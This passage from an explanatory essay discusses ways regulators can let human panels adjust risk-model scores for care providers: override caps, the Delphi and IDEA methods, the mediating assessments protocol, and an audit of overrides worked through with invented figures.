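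Another option is to cap how far reviewers can change a score, which limits the damage when a reviewer is wrong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' test results using a model they knew was imperfect. People were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly, and they made better predictions as a result.

A cap on the size of overrides would block some of the best ones if reviewers are like the demand planners whose large changes helped more than their small ones. A rule that let reviewers move a care home by only one risk category would allow plenty of tinkering but prevent an urgent visit to a home that had just lost its nurses. A regulator could set a narrow limit for ordinary adjustments and allow a change of any size when a reviewer documents a decisive fact missing from the model.

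### The Delphi method

The Delphi method tries to keep the benefits of discussion without letting loud or senior people dominate. It usually works as follows.

1. A facilitator sends the same question to each expert, who answers alone and gives reasons.
2. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. Each expert privately considers the summary and gives a revised answer.
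4. The facilitator repeats this until the answers stop changing much, then takes the average or the median.

When experts share information anonymously, one can learn that another knows about a resignation without learning whether that person is the chief inspector. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, recommend this anonymous method along with a related one, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). In IDEA, experts make a private estimate, talk to each other, and then make a second private estimate, without having to reach a consensus.

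Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed the trials of Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of separate judgements in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, lost in one and tied in two. This is fairly good evidence that Delphi is a better way to run a panel, although many of the participants were students answering questions outside their expertise. Because the trials only compared groups of people with each other, they do not show that a Delphi panel would beat a good risk model, or that its changes would improve one.

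### The mediating assessments protocol

Kahneman designed another procedure, the mediating assessments protocol, with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, who both study business decisions. They started from job interviews, where dozens of studies have found that people choose better when they rate separate qualities than when they form a general impression. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* sets out the protocol's three main rules.

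1. Before looking at any case, the organisation chooses a handful of factors to assess.
2. People rate each factor separately, using only the evidence about that factor and without influencing one another.
3. Nobody discusses the overall decision until all the ratings are complete and on display, unless a fact emerges that settles the matter by itself.

For a hospital, the factors might be staffing, leadership, safety incidents and complaints. Reviewers would rate staffing from the staffing records alone, ignoring the hospital's reputation and any recent scandal. Lovallo suggests comparing each case with named past ones, such as by asking whether a hospital's leadership belongs with the best quarter that the panel has seen. This gives reviewers a common scale. The Dutch inspectors needed one, because some refused on principle to use "no risk" and others avoided "very high risk" to stay on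 good terms with nursing homes.

At the end, the panel makes an overall judgement with the ratings in front of it. The protocol gives the factors no fixed weights, a practical concession to executives, who dislike formulas that leave no room for intuition. Dawes's research gives good reason to doubt this choice. A regulator could instead combine the ratings by a rule. Neumann (2021) cites research finding that combining information this way can improve predictions of people's performance by 50 per cent.

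There is little direct evidence for the protocol itself. Lovallo describes a venture capital firm that adopted it. The firm's staff thought it saved time and had improved several decisions, but Lovallo says that quantitative effects "will take years to assess". Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of the whole procedure since.

A structured form can also do little to improve consistency. In the randomised trial that formed part of their research, Tuijn and colleagues gave nine inspectors a revised form for judging nursing homes, while 15 used the old one. The new form described good practice instead of faults, and inspectors had to tick every aspect that applied. Reliability rose only from 0.47 to 0.48 for the cases on professionalism and from 0.35 to 0.40 for those on pressure ulcers, and inspectors differed more than before in their average strictness. Nobody had trained them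 to use the new form. The meeting, at which inspectors argued about actual cases, improved their consistency far more than the form did.

### An audit of overrides

A regulator can find out whether its own panel helps by keeping a log and doing some extra inspections. For every provider, staff would record the original score, each reviewer's separate judgement, the panel's decision and the reason for any override. They would have to save the original score before the review so nobody could later replace it with the panel's version.

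The regulator would then need inspection results for four groups, because the score may be high or low and the panel may accept or change it. Suppose a model scores 1,000 providers and the regulator promptly inspects every provider rated high-risk after review. Those inspections cover two of the groups, so the regulator only has to add a random sample of the providers it would otherwise not inspect. The figures below are invented.

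| Score and panel's decision | Providers | Inspected | Found to be poor | Estimated poor in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, panel accepted | 240 | 240 | 132 | 132 |
| Low, panel raised to high | 40 | 40 | 18 | 18 |
| High, panel lowered to low | 60 | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Low, panel accepted | 660 | 60 | 6 | 66 |

The panel made 54 correct overrides (18 scores raised and about 36 lowered) and 46 harmful ones (22 raised and about 24 lowered). It slightly improved accuracy, since its decisions were wrong for 220 providers and the score alone would have been wrong for 228. It corrected 24 per cent of the model's errors and made 6 per cent of its correct scores wrong.

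The result changes if a missed failure is five times as bad as a wasted inspection. By raising scores, the panel found 18 poor providers, which is as good as avoiding 90 wasted inspections, but it also caused 22 wasted inspections, for a net gain of 68. By lowering scores, it avoided 36 wasted inspections but missed 24 poor providers, which is as bad as 120 wasted inspections, for a net loss of 84. Overall, the panel did harm equivalent to 16 wasted inspections, even though most of its overrides were correct.

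The audit inspected only half of the lowered group, so the net gain of eight providers has a margin of error of about 15 either way, and the audit could not show that the panel had improved accuracy. The loss of 84 from lowering scores is clearer, with a margin of about 45. Visiting the other 30 providers in that group would remove this sampling error.

Whether overriding improved accuracy depends only on the overridden cases. The regulator needs the sample of accepted low scores to estimate how many failures both the model and the panel missed. In this example the estimate is about 66, far more than the panel created or corrected, but with a sample of only 60 the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 135.

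As in a trial, the visiting inspectors should not know how each provider was selected. A second inspector should independently judge some of the same providers, to show how much of the apparent error comes from the inspections. Staff should choose the sample of providers at random and visit them soon after the panel meets, before they have time to change.

Because the log contains each reviewer's separate judgement, the regulator could also check whether a majority vote without a meeting would have done as well. It could then look at the results by type of override. Given the figures above, it would let the panel keep raising scores but require documented evidence of a decisive fact before lowering them.
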